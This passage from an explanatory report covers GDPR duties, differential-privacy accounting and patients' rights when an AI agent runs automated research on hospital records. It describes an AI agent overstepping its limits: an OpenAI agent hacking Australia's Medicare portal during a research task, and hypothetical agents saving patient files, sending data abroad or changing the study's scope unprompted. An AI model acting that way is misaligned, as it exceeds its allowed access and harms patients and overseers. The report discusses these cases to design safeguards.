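A model trained on patient records raises a different risk, because it may memorise some of them. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, developed memorisation tests for models trained on coded hospital records and ran them on a publicly available one. They gave the model part of a patient's history and checked whether it returned sensitive details from the rest. The model revealed more when the tester already knew more about the patient.

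This finding is partly reassuring, because someone who has the dozen laboratory results needed to extract one diagnosis has probably already seen the patient's record. The tests also had to separate memorisation from ordinary prediction. A model can predict diabetes from an insulin prescription by using general medical patterns, but if it returns a rare diagnosis that nothing else in the patient's history suggests, it may have memorised that patient's record. A hospital would have to make this distinction before sharing a model trained by a pipeline like CARIS.

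### How harmless tables reveal one person

Statistics about groups can also expose individuals. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

The same can happen in the heart-failure study. Suppose one table shows that 12 of the 60 heart-failure patients at a small clinic took an antipsychotic. A second table, made by the agent to check whether very old patients distorted the result, leaves out everyone over 90 and shows 11 of 59. The two tables differ by one patient, who must be over 90 and have taken the drug. Both counts are above ten, a common minimum for publishing, so both tables would pass if checked separately.

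A result can also reveal information about a patient without any subtraction. If a table shows that all 14 patients in a group have a psychiatric diagnosis, anyone who knows that a particular person is in the group learns that the person has such a diagnosis.

Human researchers create these problems too, but they publish few versions of each table. A pipeline routinely produces variants, because rerunning an analysis without a subgroup is a normal test of whether a finding is robust. Its 1,200 analyses can be paired in 719,400 ways, and some disclosures only emerge when three or more tables are combined. Most of these results will never appear in the paper, but they may remain in logs, notes and the vendor's systems.

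### Measuring the build-up with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit what results reveal about any one person. The software adds random noise so that each result would have been almost as likely if that person had not been in the data. To find out whether an inference depends on someone's record, the EDPB similarly suggests in its draft producing the data again without that record and checking whether the inference still works.

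Formally, an analysis *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person, and any set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ.

A smaller privacy loss, ε, gives more protection. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including one patient's data can make any result at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as likely, so a reader learns very little about that patient.

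The losses accumulate. Under simple addition, 1,200 analyses at 0.1 each have a total loss of 120. The corresponding factor, e^120, has 53 digits, so the guarantee is worthless. The advanced composition formula gives a tighter bound for *k* analyses if the user accepts a small δ:

ε(total) = ε × √(2*k* × ln(1/δ)) + *k* × ε × (e^ε − 1).

With *k* = 1,200, ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, the first term is 18.2 and the second 12.6, so the total is about 31. The formula holds even if the agent chooses each analysis after seeing the previous results, so it suits a pipeline. But e^31 is still in the tens of trillions. Both totals are worst-case limits, and the actual exposure would probably be much smaller. Even so, the hospital could not use either figure to reassure patients.

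A lower total ε requires more noise. For a simple count, the usual noise at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 14 patients. If 1,000 of 10,000 heart-failure patients take a drug, chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 30. The noise raises it to 33, which makes the confidence interval roughly 11% wider. If 30 of 300 patients take the drug, the noise nearly triples the uncertainty. Results for small groups, where patients most need protection, therefore lose the most accuracy.

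To keep the total for 1,200 analyses at 1, a fairly strict level, the hospital would have to limit each analysis to about 0.005. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 270 patients, and even the confidence interval for the common drug would be nine times as wide. Almost none of the study's results would be precise enough to use.

The hospital could instead let the pipeline work on exact data inside a secure processing environment and add noise only to the results it releases. Twenty released counts at 0.05 each would add up to 1, and the common drug's interval would be about 37% wider. This plan is more realistic, but the software picks the 20 results after looking at the exact data, so the choice itself reveals something that the total of 1 does not cover. The agent and anyone who can read its logs would also have the exact results.

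Privacy losses also add up across studies of the same patients. If next month's kidney study uses these records, its loss is added to the total from the heart-failure study. A hospital would need one running account for its database, because otherwise each project could stay within its own limit while the patients' exposure kept growing.

Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. The pipeline could still establish that people on a certain drug have more heart failure, and an employer could use this against someone who was never in the data. The EDPB takes a similar view of anonymity. If a bank uses an anonymised dataset to predict that a new customer will not repay a loan, the prediction is personal data about that customer, but the dataset can remain anonymous.

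### Safeguards under Article 89

Article 89(1) GDPR requires safeguards for all research on personal data, whatever the lawful basis. The EDPB treats a risk analysis as the starting point, and a study of 200,000 health records needs a full impact assessment. Under Article 35, the hospital must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to patients and set out how it will address them. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

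The EDPB expects the assessment to cover privacy and also other harms, such as discrimination, stigma and damage to reputation, including effects on relatives. It should also address what happens if researchers combine datasets, keep them after the project or publish the results. The assessment could lead the hospital to block web access, or to ban tables by neighbourhood, before the run begins. But it includes only the risks someone foresaw, so an unexpected decision by the agent to save a patient-level file would fall outside it. The hospital must review the assessment when the risk changes, and could list events that trigger a review, such as a new data source or a new version of the language model.

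Output checks screen data as they leave the controlled environment. Software can block files with one row per patient, hide counts below ten and round the rest. These checks would prevent the most common accidents, but they would have missed the two antipsychotic tables unless the software compared each new table with all those already released. Trained models are harder to check because they have no table cells with counts to hide or round.

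In a *federated analysis*, each hospital runs the same code on its own records and sends back only summaries. There is no central copy to steal, and each hospital can decide which queries to run. But summaries can still expose people, particularly when a small hospital has only one patient in a category. If two hospitals publish a combined count, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. With more partners, encryption can hide the separate contributions so that everyone sees only the total.

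The agent's memory needs its own rules because it lasts longer than the run. The hospital could give each study a separate store with an expiry date, and let the agent add a note to a shared store only after a check confirms that the note contains no patient data. This would keep the heart-failure files out of the kidney study and let staff delete them from one place. Deleting a store would not remove copies in the vendor's backups or change a model that the vendor had trained on the agent's transcripts, so the contract has to cover both. Even a note written as a general lesson can identify someone, for example "exclude the 97-year-old with two transplants, who distorts the model".

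Logs record which tables the agent queried and what it received. The hospital needs them to calculate the total privacy loss and find out whose data has leaked. Logs alone do not prevent leaks, but software that reads them during the run can pause the agent when a query looks wrong. Logs can also leak data themselves, because a failed query may print patient rows in its error message. It is safer to record only the query, the tables, the number of rows and the outcome, and to store the log where the agent cannot change it.

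A person should approve everything before it leaves the hospital, including the paper, code and notes. A cardiologist might notice that a table about one valley's only dialysis patients points to a family that everyone there knows, which no rule on minimum counts would detect. No reviewer can compare 719,400 pairs of tables, so the software should do that and refer doubtful cases to the reviewer. Approval before release does not address data that the agent has already read or sent to an outside language model.

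The EDPB's list of possible safeguards also includes oversight boards with patient representatives, penalties for attempted re-identification, and a promise not to use the results to affect participants. When an agent runs the analyses, one of the most useful is to have a trusted third party create the code numbers and hold the key. The agent could not then undo the coding directly, even if it obtained every password in the research department, though it could still try to identify patients by matching records with other data.

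### When data escape

If these measures fail, the hospital may have to report a personal data breach. A breach can be accidental or deliberate, and includes the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it. If an agent writes psychiatric prescriptions to a log that the vendor's support staff can read, it has probably caused a breach.

Article 33 requires the controller to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. If the risk to patients is high, which is likely for psychiatric data, Article 34 normally requires the hospital to tell the patients too.

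Suppose the agent exposes a file on Saturday and a data manager discovers it at nine on Monday morning. The hospital then has until nine on Thursday morning to report the breach to the regulator. Its first report can be incomplete, and it must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not have to report. A hospital that never reads its logs may not become aware of a breach for months, but it would then have to explain its poor security to the regulator.

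A security incident can also turn anonymous data into personal data. If a hospital shares a file that is anonymous only because a second table is secret, and that table leaks, the people in the file may become identifiable. The EDPB expects the organisation that suffered the incident to work out its role and whether it has to notify anyone.

Disclosure can be slow when an agent breaks into somebody else's system, as an incident in Australia shows. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

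Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach and that officials were furious about the delay. Emails and text messages cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) showed delays in Canberra too. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

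The GDPR did not apply to this incident, and its 72-hour rule for reporting breaches might not have produced a faster warning if it had. The controller of the breached data must make the report, and the 72 hours start when it becomes aware of the breach. A European health agency could not report a breach it had not heard about. The company behind the agent would have to warn the agency if it were the agency's processor, but Article 33 does not clearly require an outside company to do so. If the files contained only statistics about large groups, there would be no personal data breach to report.

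A hospital that uses a hosted pipeline can partly close this gap through its contract with the vendor. It could require the vendor to report within a day if the agent accesses any system outside the approved list, whether or not that system held personal data. It could then warn the other organisation and check whether the hospital also has a duty to notify.

The Omnibus would relax the rules on reporting breaches. The Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours, but a lawyer at White & Case expected this to make little difference because first reports are brief anyway. Under a more important change, described in Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package*, controllers would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported both changes, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.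 The Council wants each member state to have one national entry point for incident reports, instead of the single EU portal that the Commission proposed.

Although the two authorities support the higher threshold, it could mean that regulators hear about fewer of the minor incidents in research pipelines from which they could learn how these systems fail. Many leaks by agents will be small, such as a few coded rows in an error message, and a hospital could reasonably judge that the risk is not high and not report them.

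## Informing patients and respecting their rights

A hospital has to tell patients that software will search their records for research, and it should do so while they can still object or withdraw. It also has to warn them about a serious leak of their data.

### What the hospital must tell patients, and when

Article 13 GDPR applies to data that a controller collects directly from people, such as the answers a patient gives in a clinic. When it collects the data, the controller must tell people who it is, why and on what lawful basis it will use the data, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights they have. If it later wants to use the data for another purpose, including research, it must tell them before it starts. Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, such as another hospital. The controller must then also state the source and categories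 of the data, usually within a month.

Article 14 also covers data the controller generates itself, as the Court of Justice held in C-169/23 (2024), a case about Hungarian Covid immunity certificates. The EDPB gives the example of a researcher who diagnoses a psychological condition from data a participant provided. So if the pipeline labels heart patients as probable dementia cases, the hospital has to consider whether it must notify them both about the reuse of their old records and about the new labels.

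Before their data are reused, patients need enough time to think about the effects and exercise their rights. The EDPB makes the length of this period depend on how intrusive the processing is, how sensitive the data are, what people reasonably expect and whether they are vulnerable, and sets no fixed number of days. Reusing psychiatric prescriptions would justify weeks of notice.

The pipeline generated its 300 hypotheses in one weekend, so no advance notice could have listed them. The notice did not need to list them, because it has to describe the purpose, and the project's objective can serve as that purpose. The hospital's notice did have a gap, though, because patients would not have learned from its single sentence about heart failure that software on a vendor's servers might open their psychiatric prescriptions.

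The hospital can write the notice from its research plan, which lists every table the agent may request. Some patients will then object to the use of a table that the agent never requests. Otherwise, the hospital would have to pause the run for several weeks each time the agent requests a table the notice doesn't cover.

### Changes that require a new notice

A controller must inform people again if a change makes its earlier notice obsolete or incomplete, unless those people could reasonably expect the change. The table applies the EDPB's examples to the heart-failure study.

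| Change | In the heart-failure example | New notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially different objective | The agent starts to predict dementia | Yes |
| New category of data | The agent requests psychiatric prescriptions, but the notice mentioned only heart medicines | Yes |
| Unexpected recipient, especially outside the European Economic Area | The agent sends patient rows to a language-model company abroad | Yes |
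| Longer storage | The agent keeps the extract for three more years | Yes, if patients would not expect it |
| Higher risk, for example from novel or untested technology | An agent takes over work that the notice attributed to researchers | Yes |
| Different lawful basis | The hospital asks for consent before the psychiatric stage | Yes |
| New controller | The vendor reuses the data for its own products | Yes |
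| New way to exercise rights | The hospital opens an online dashboard | Yes |
| Another hypothesis within the objective | The agent tests one more heart drug | No |

An agent could make any of the first four changes during a run without hospital staff deciding on it. The software should therefore block these changes until the hospital has informed patients and the waiting period has ended.

Of the changes that can call for a new notice, a change in technology is the easiest to overlook, because the question, data and patients may all stay the same. A hospital that has studied heart failure for years with its own statisticians should tell patients when it hands the work to an AI agent. It probably does not need to notify them again each time the vendor updates the language model, but an update that gave the agent web access would justify a new notice because it would make re-identification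 more likely.

Adding a new type of data within a category that patients already know about normally requires no new notice. This gives hospitals a reason to write vague notices, but a notice that says only "health data" should not count as covering a therapist's notes, because the duty to inform depends on reasonable expectations and few patients would expect that phrase to include therapy. A notice can be short and still leave little room for argument, as in "all prescribed medicines, including psychiatric medicines".

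### Reaching 200,000 people

Article 14 of the GDPR excuses a controller from informing people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Article 13, which governs most of the heart-failure hospital's own records, excuses the controller only if people already have the information. A second hospital that received the same records could therefore rely on disproportionate effort, while the hospital that collected them could not.

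The EDPB narrows this difference. It says a controller that did not anticipate research when it collected the data, and has no contact details, should make reasonable efforts to find them. If that fails, the controller should inform people indirectly, for example through a website, posters in clinics and pharmacies, local newspapers or patients' organisations. Much of this advice cites a recital in the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which legislators have not adopted. The advice would not excuse the heart-failure hospital from informing patients directly, because a hospital normally has its patients' addresses. A controller that knowingly deletes contact details and then fails to inform people may breach the GDPR.

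For the second hospital, the number of patients, outdated addresses and data more than ten years old all support a claim that informing patients would take disproportionate effort. If a letter cost €1, writing to 200,000 people would cost €200,000. But some countries give residents a digital mailbox linked to their identity number, and a hospital that can send messages through it has a much weaker claim. The hospital also has to weigh the effort against the effect on patients of not knowing, taking account of safeguards. It cannot skip the letters on the ground that they would cost more than the pipeline's weekend of work, because the cost of the study is irrelevant to that comparison.

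The controller could also argue that informing patients would seriously impair the research, because some would object and their objections would distort the results. The EDPB accepts an argument like this for a study of reported child abuse, in which the alleged abusers would inevitably object. Heart patients have no comparable motive to object, and informing them would not change blood-pressure readings that have already been recorded.

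A project web page is the most practical way to keep patients informed after the first notice. The EDPB also recommends considering a privacy dashboard, where people can exercise their rights and withdraw consent, and a phone or postal contact point for those who do not use the internet. In long-running research, controllers should invite people to leave contact details even if the study does not need them. If several hospitals take part, they should coordinate their pages.

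A pipeline could update such a page automatically after a researcher approves each change. Listing all 300 hypotheses would make the important information hard to find, so the page should show the objective, the categories of data, the questions that reach the confirmatory stage and the results. It should also show the date after which the hospital can no longer remove someone from the analysis. Few former patients will look for a page they have never heard of, so the first individual notice remains important.

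The Omnibus would add a research exception to Article 13. Muldowney and O'Hara's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* describes the Commission's version as easing information duties in specified circumstances. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, would exempt a controller that reuses its own data for research from informing people individually if this was impossible or took disproportionate effort. The controller would still have to make reasonable efforts to find contact details, and otherwise publish the information in a way that reaches as many patients as possible.

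In its March analysis, EDRi recommended allowing the exception only where notice would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. It also recommended that controllers justify each use of the exception in writing, and that the exception not cover large-scale commercial reuse such as AI training. The June draft would mainly help hospitals with old records and lost addresses, since a hospital with current contact details would still have to write to its patients.

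### Access and objection

Patients need to know what data a hospital holds about them before they can challenge it. Article 15 gives them a right to a copy of their personal data, including any risk score the pipeline has produced about them. If a partner holds only coded records, it may be unable to tell which one is the patient's, so the EDPB suggests telling patients how to exercise their rights, for example by giving them their code.

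The Omnibus would let controllers refuse access requests made with an abusive intention. EDRi wants the law to confirm that a request is not abusive just because it is broad or exploratory. In automated research, a patient who does not know what the software looked for can only make a broad request.

If the hospital relies on a public interest task or legitimate interest, patients can object under Article 21(1) on grounds relating to their particular situation. A patient who has a rare disease or is related to one of the researchers might fear that others could recognise their record. A brief explanation is not in itself a reason to dismiss an objection, and the hospital can ask for more detail.

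Under Article 21(6), the hospital may reject a patient's objection to the use of their data for research if the processing is necessary for a task carried out for reasons of public interest. The EDPB extends this to private controllers whose legitimate interest coincides with a public interest. But the hospital has to show that it strictly needs the patient's data when the patient objects, which depends partly on how many other patients are in the study. Article 89(2) also allows member states to limit the rights of access, correction, restriction and objection for research.

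A hospital normally has a month to answer a request, and a pipeline could complete several studies in that time. Article 18 lets patients who have objected under Article 21(1) demand that the hospital restrict the use of their data while it considers the objection. The simplest way to comply is to block the agent's access to the record as soon as the objection arrives.

### Erasure and large datasets

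Patients can ask the hospital to erase their data if, for example, they have withdrawn consent, they have successfully objected, or the hospital no longer needs the data. The hospital can refuse under Article 17(3)(d) if erasure is likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB treats this as a high threshold and expects the hospital to assess each request separately.

Refusing a patient's request to have their data removed is harder to justify when the dataset is large. The width of a confidence interval is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of patients. Removing one of 10,000 heart-failure patients therefore widens the interval by about 0.005%, and losing 2% of them at random would widen it by only 1%. Removing one of 12 patients with a rare inherited heart condition widens the interval by more than 4%, and might remove the only person with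 a particular symptom.

Patients rarely leave a study at random, which gives the hospital a better argument for refusing some requests. If many people on antipsychotics left because they feared stigma, the results for those drugs could become misleading, however many patients remained. The hospital would need evidence of this, and it would still have to consider each patient's circumstances. A study that follows trends over time is also more vulnerable to departures while it is in progress. If the hospital expects to refuse some requests, it should say so in its notice.

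### The opt-out from the European Health Data Space

Article 71 of the European Health Data Space Regulation will give patients a stronger right, allowing them to opt out of the reuse of their records under the Regulation at any time, without giving a reason, and to change their minds later. Member states may create narrow exceptions, for example for public health bodies that need the data for important research and cannot obtain them in time by other means.

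The opt-out applies only to permits granted after the patient opts out. If an access body issues a ten-year permit in January 2030 and a patient opts out in February, researchers could keep using that patient's data under the permit until 2040. This matters more with an automated pipeline, which could test thousands of further hypotheses under one permit. The opt-out also does not cover research that a hospital does on its own records outside the Health Data Space. The patient would have to object to that research or withdraw consent separately.

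### Following one patient's withdrawal

A patient who gave broad consent to heart research may withdraw it after the automated pipeline has already processed their data. Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful, but the hospital must stop using the data on the basis of that consent. It should not switch the same study to legitimate interest to keep the patient's record, because it had told the patient that the choice was theirs.

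After a patient withdraws consent, the hospital keeps the original care records, as national law usually requires, but marks them as unavailable for research that relies on consent. The pipeline should check that mark at the start of every run, because an old list of available records would put the patient back into the next study.

When a patient withdraws consent, whoever holds the key looks up the patient's code, and the hospital deletes the matching rows from the working extract and every file derived from it. The hospital must also instruct the vendor to delete its copies. The EDPB expects erasure after withdrawal unless another lawful basis justifies keeping the data. The hospital might want to keep the dataset intact so that others can check the published results, but with 200,000 patients it could rarely show that losing one patient's data would seriously impair those checks. It could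 keep the analysis code and a list of deletions to explain why a rerun gives slightly different numbers.

General lessons that identify nobody can stay in the agent's notes. The hospital has to search patient-level files for the patient's code. Free text is harder to search because a note may describe the patient without giving the code. Keeping a separate store for each study makes the search manageable.

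If a patient leaves the study after the results are published, the hospital does not have to retract the paper or recalculate its averages, provided the published tables are anonymous. Recalculating could reveal something about that patient to anyone who compared the old and new tables. If a published table identifies the patient, the hospital has to correct it.

Whether patients can exercise their data protection rights over a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that a model can be anonymous if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it is insignificant. A formula with 40 coefficients, fitted to 200,000 patients, will usually meet that test, and if it doesn't, the hospital could refit it without the patient's data in minutes. A large model that has memorised a patient's rare diagnosis contains personal data,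 and blocking the diagnosis in its answers would not remove it from the model.

Retraining from scratch removes a patient's influence most reliably but may be expensive. A developer can prepare for withdrawals by splitting the patients into 20 groups, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. When a patient withdraws, only that group's model needs retraining, though the combined model may be less accurate than one trained on all the patients together. Methods that adjust a finished model to "unlearn" a record are cheaper, but proving that they worked is difficult. The hospital should choose a method before training, because foreseeable expense is a poor excuse for not retraining.

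### When the software decides about a person

Article 22 protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decisions use health data, the hospital also needs explicit consent or a law on substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. A research law under Article 9(2)(j) may therefore let the hospital study patients' records, but it is not enough to let software make such decisions about those patients.

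The leading judgment is C-634/21, from December 2023. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

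A population-level finding does not raise this problem. If the heart-failure paper reports that people on a certain drug have 20% more heart failure, that finding is not a decision about any patient in the study, even if doctors later prescribe the drug less often.

Selecting patients for a trial is a more borderline case. If the pipeline ranks patients and emails invitations to the top 500, being left out of a study of a diet app is unlikely to be a significant effect, but being left out of a trial of the only promising treatment for a fatal disease could be. Having a doctor review the 500 names would help only partly, because the software alone would still have rejected everyone else. The doctor should also check a sample of the rejected patients and the criteria that excluded them.

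Flagging a patient as possibly having an undiagnosed disease is not necessarily a decision under Article 22. It is more like one if the software enters the flag in the medical record, books a test or informs an insurer without a clinician's judgment. Article 22 probably does not apply if a doctor examines the record and decides whether to call the patient, rather than simply following the software.

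Feeding a risk score back into care most resembles the SCHUFA case. Suppose nurses invite every patient with a score above 20% to a heart clinic, and nobody else. The score then determines who gets an early examination, even though a person sends the letters. The judgment concerned a score that a separate company produced for decisions about a contract, so whether it applies inside a hospital is not settled, but the Court's concern about gaps in protection would apply here too. For the decision not to be solely automated, a clinician would need to consider other information, have the authority to depart from the score and sometimes do so. Using scores in care is also a different purpose from research, and software that guides individual treatment may have to meet the EU's rules on medical devices.

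Where Article 22 applies, patients can ask for an explanation. In C-203/22 (2025), a case about an Austrian credit check, the Court of Justice required the controller to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, and held that providing a complex formula is not enough. A hospital that cannot explain how its agent produced a score should not use that score to decide who gets care.

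The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have rewritten Article 22. According to EDRi, the Council deleted the change in its first draft but restored part of it in the June text. The Council would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. This would make little difference to hospitals, because necessity for a contract does not satisfy the additional condition for health data.

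### Findings that nobody was looking for

The pipeline may detect a problem that a patient's doctors missed, such as several dangerously high potassium results that nobody acted on. Whether the hospital must tell the patient depends mainly on national health law, doctors' professional duties and the conditions of the ethics approval, rather than on the GDPR. The research plan should name a clinician who checks such findings and specify when the key holder may reveal the patient's identity.

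A prediction is harder to handle than a missed test result. Suppose 2,000 of the 200,000 patients have undiagnosed dementia, and the pipeline's label correctly flags 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 1,600 people with dementia and 19,800 without it, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. Writing to all 21,400 people would needlessly frighten nearly 20,000 of them. The hospital should treat the label as a lead for research until a proper study shows that it works, and should not put it in anyone's medical record.

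Some patients do not want to know what research discovers about their health. The EDPB accepts that a controller may be justified in withholding these discoveries if national law allows people to ask not to be told. The controller must still tell those people that it uses their data for research. The hospital should ask about their wishes before the study starts, because a later letter asking "Would you like to know what we found?" reveals that there is something to know. It also has to record the answer where other systems can read it. Otherwise, a privacy dashboard that displays every risk score could show patients what they had asked not to be told.

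Genetic findings can affect relatives. If the pipeline found a variant that causes sudden cardiac death, respecting a patient's wish not to know could leave a daughter unaware that she should be tested. Which interest prevails depends on national law, and the hospital should involve a genetic counsellor before contacting either of them.

Under the Health Data Space Regulation, researchers will have to tell the access body about any significant finding concerning a patient's health. The access body will pass it to the hospital or other organisation that supplied the data, which will inform the patient or their doctor under the conditions in national law, unless the patient has asked not to know. This process suits a researcher who notices one overlooked tumour, but if a pipeline sent 21,400 unverified dementia flags through it, hospitals would have to sort them by hand. Researchers should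 therefore confirm that a finding is reliable before reporting it.
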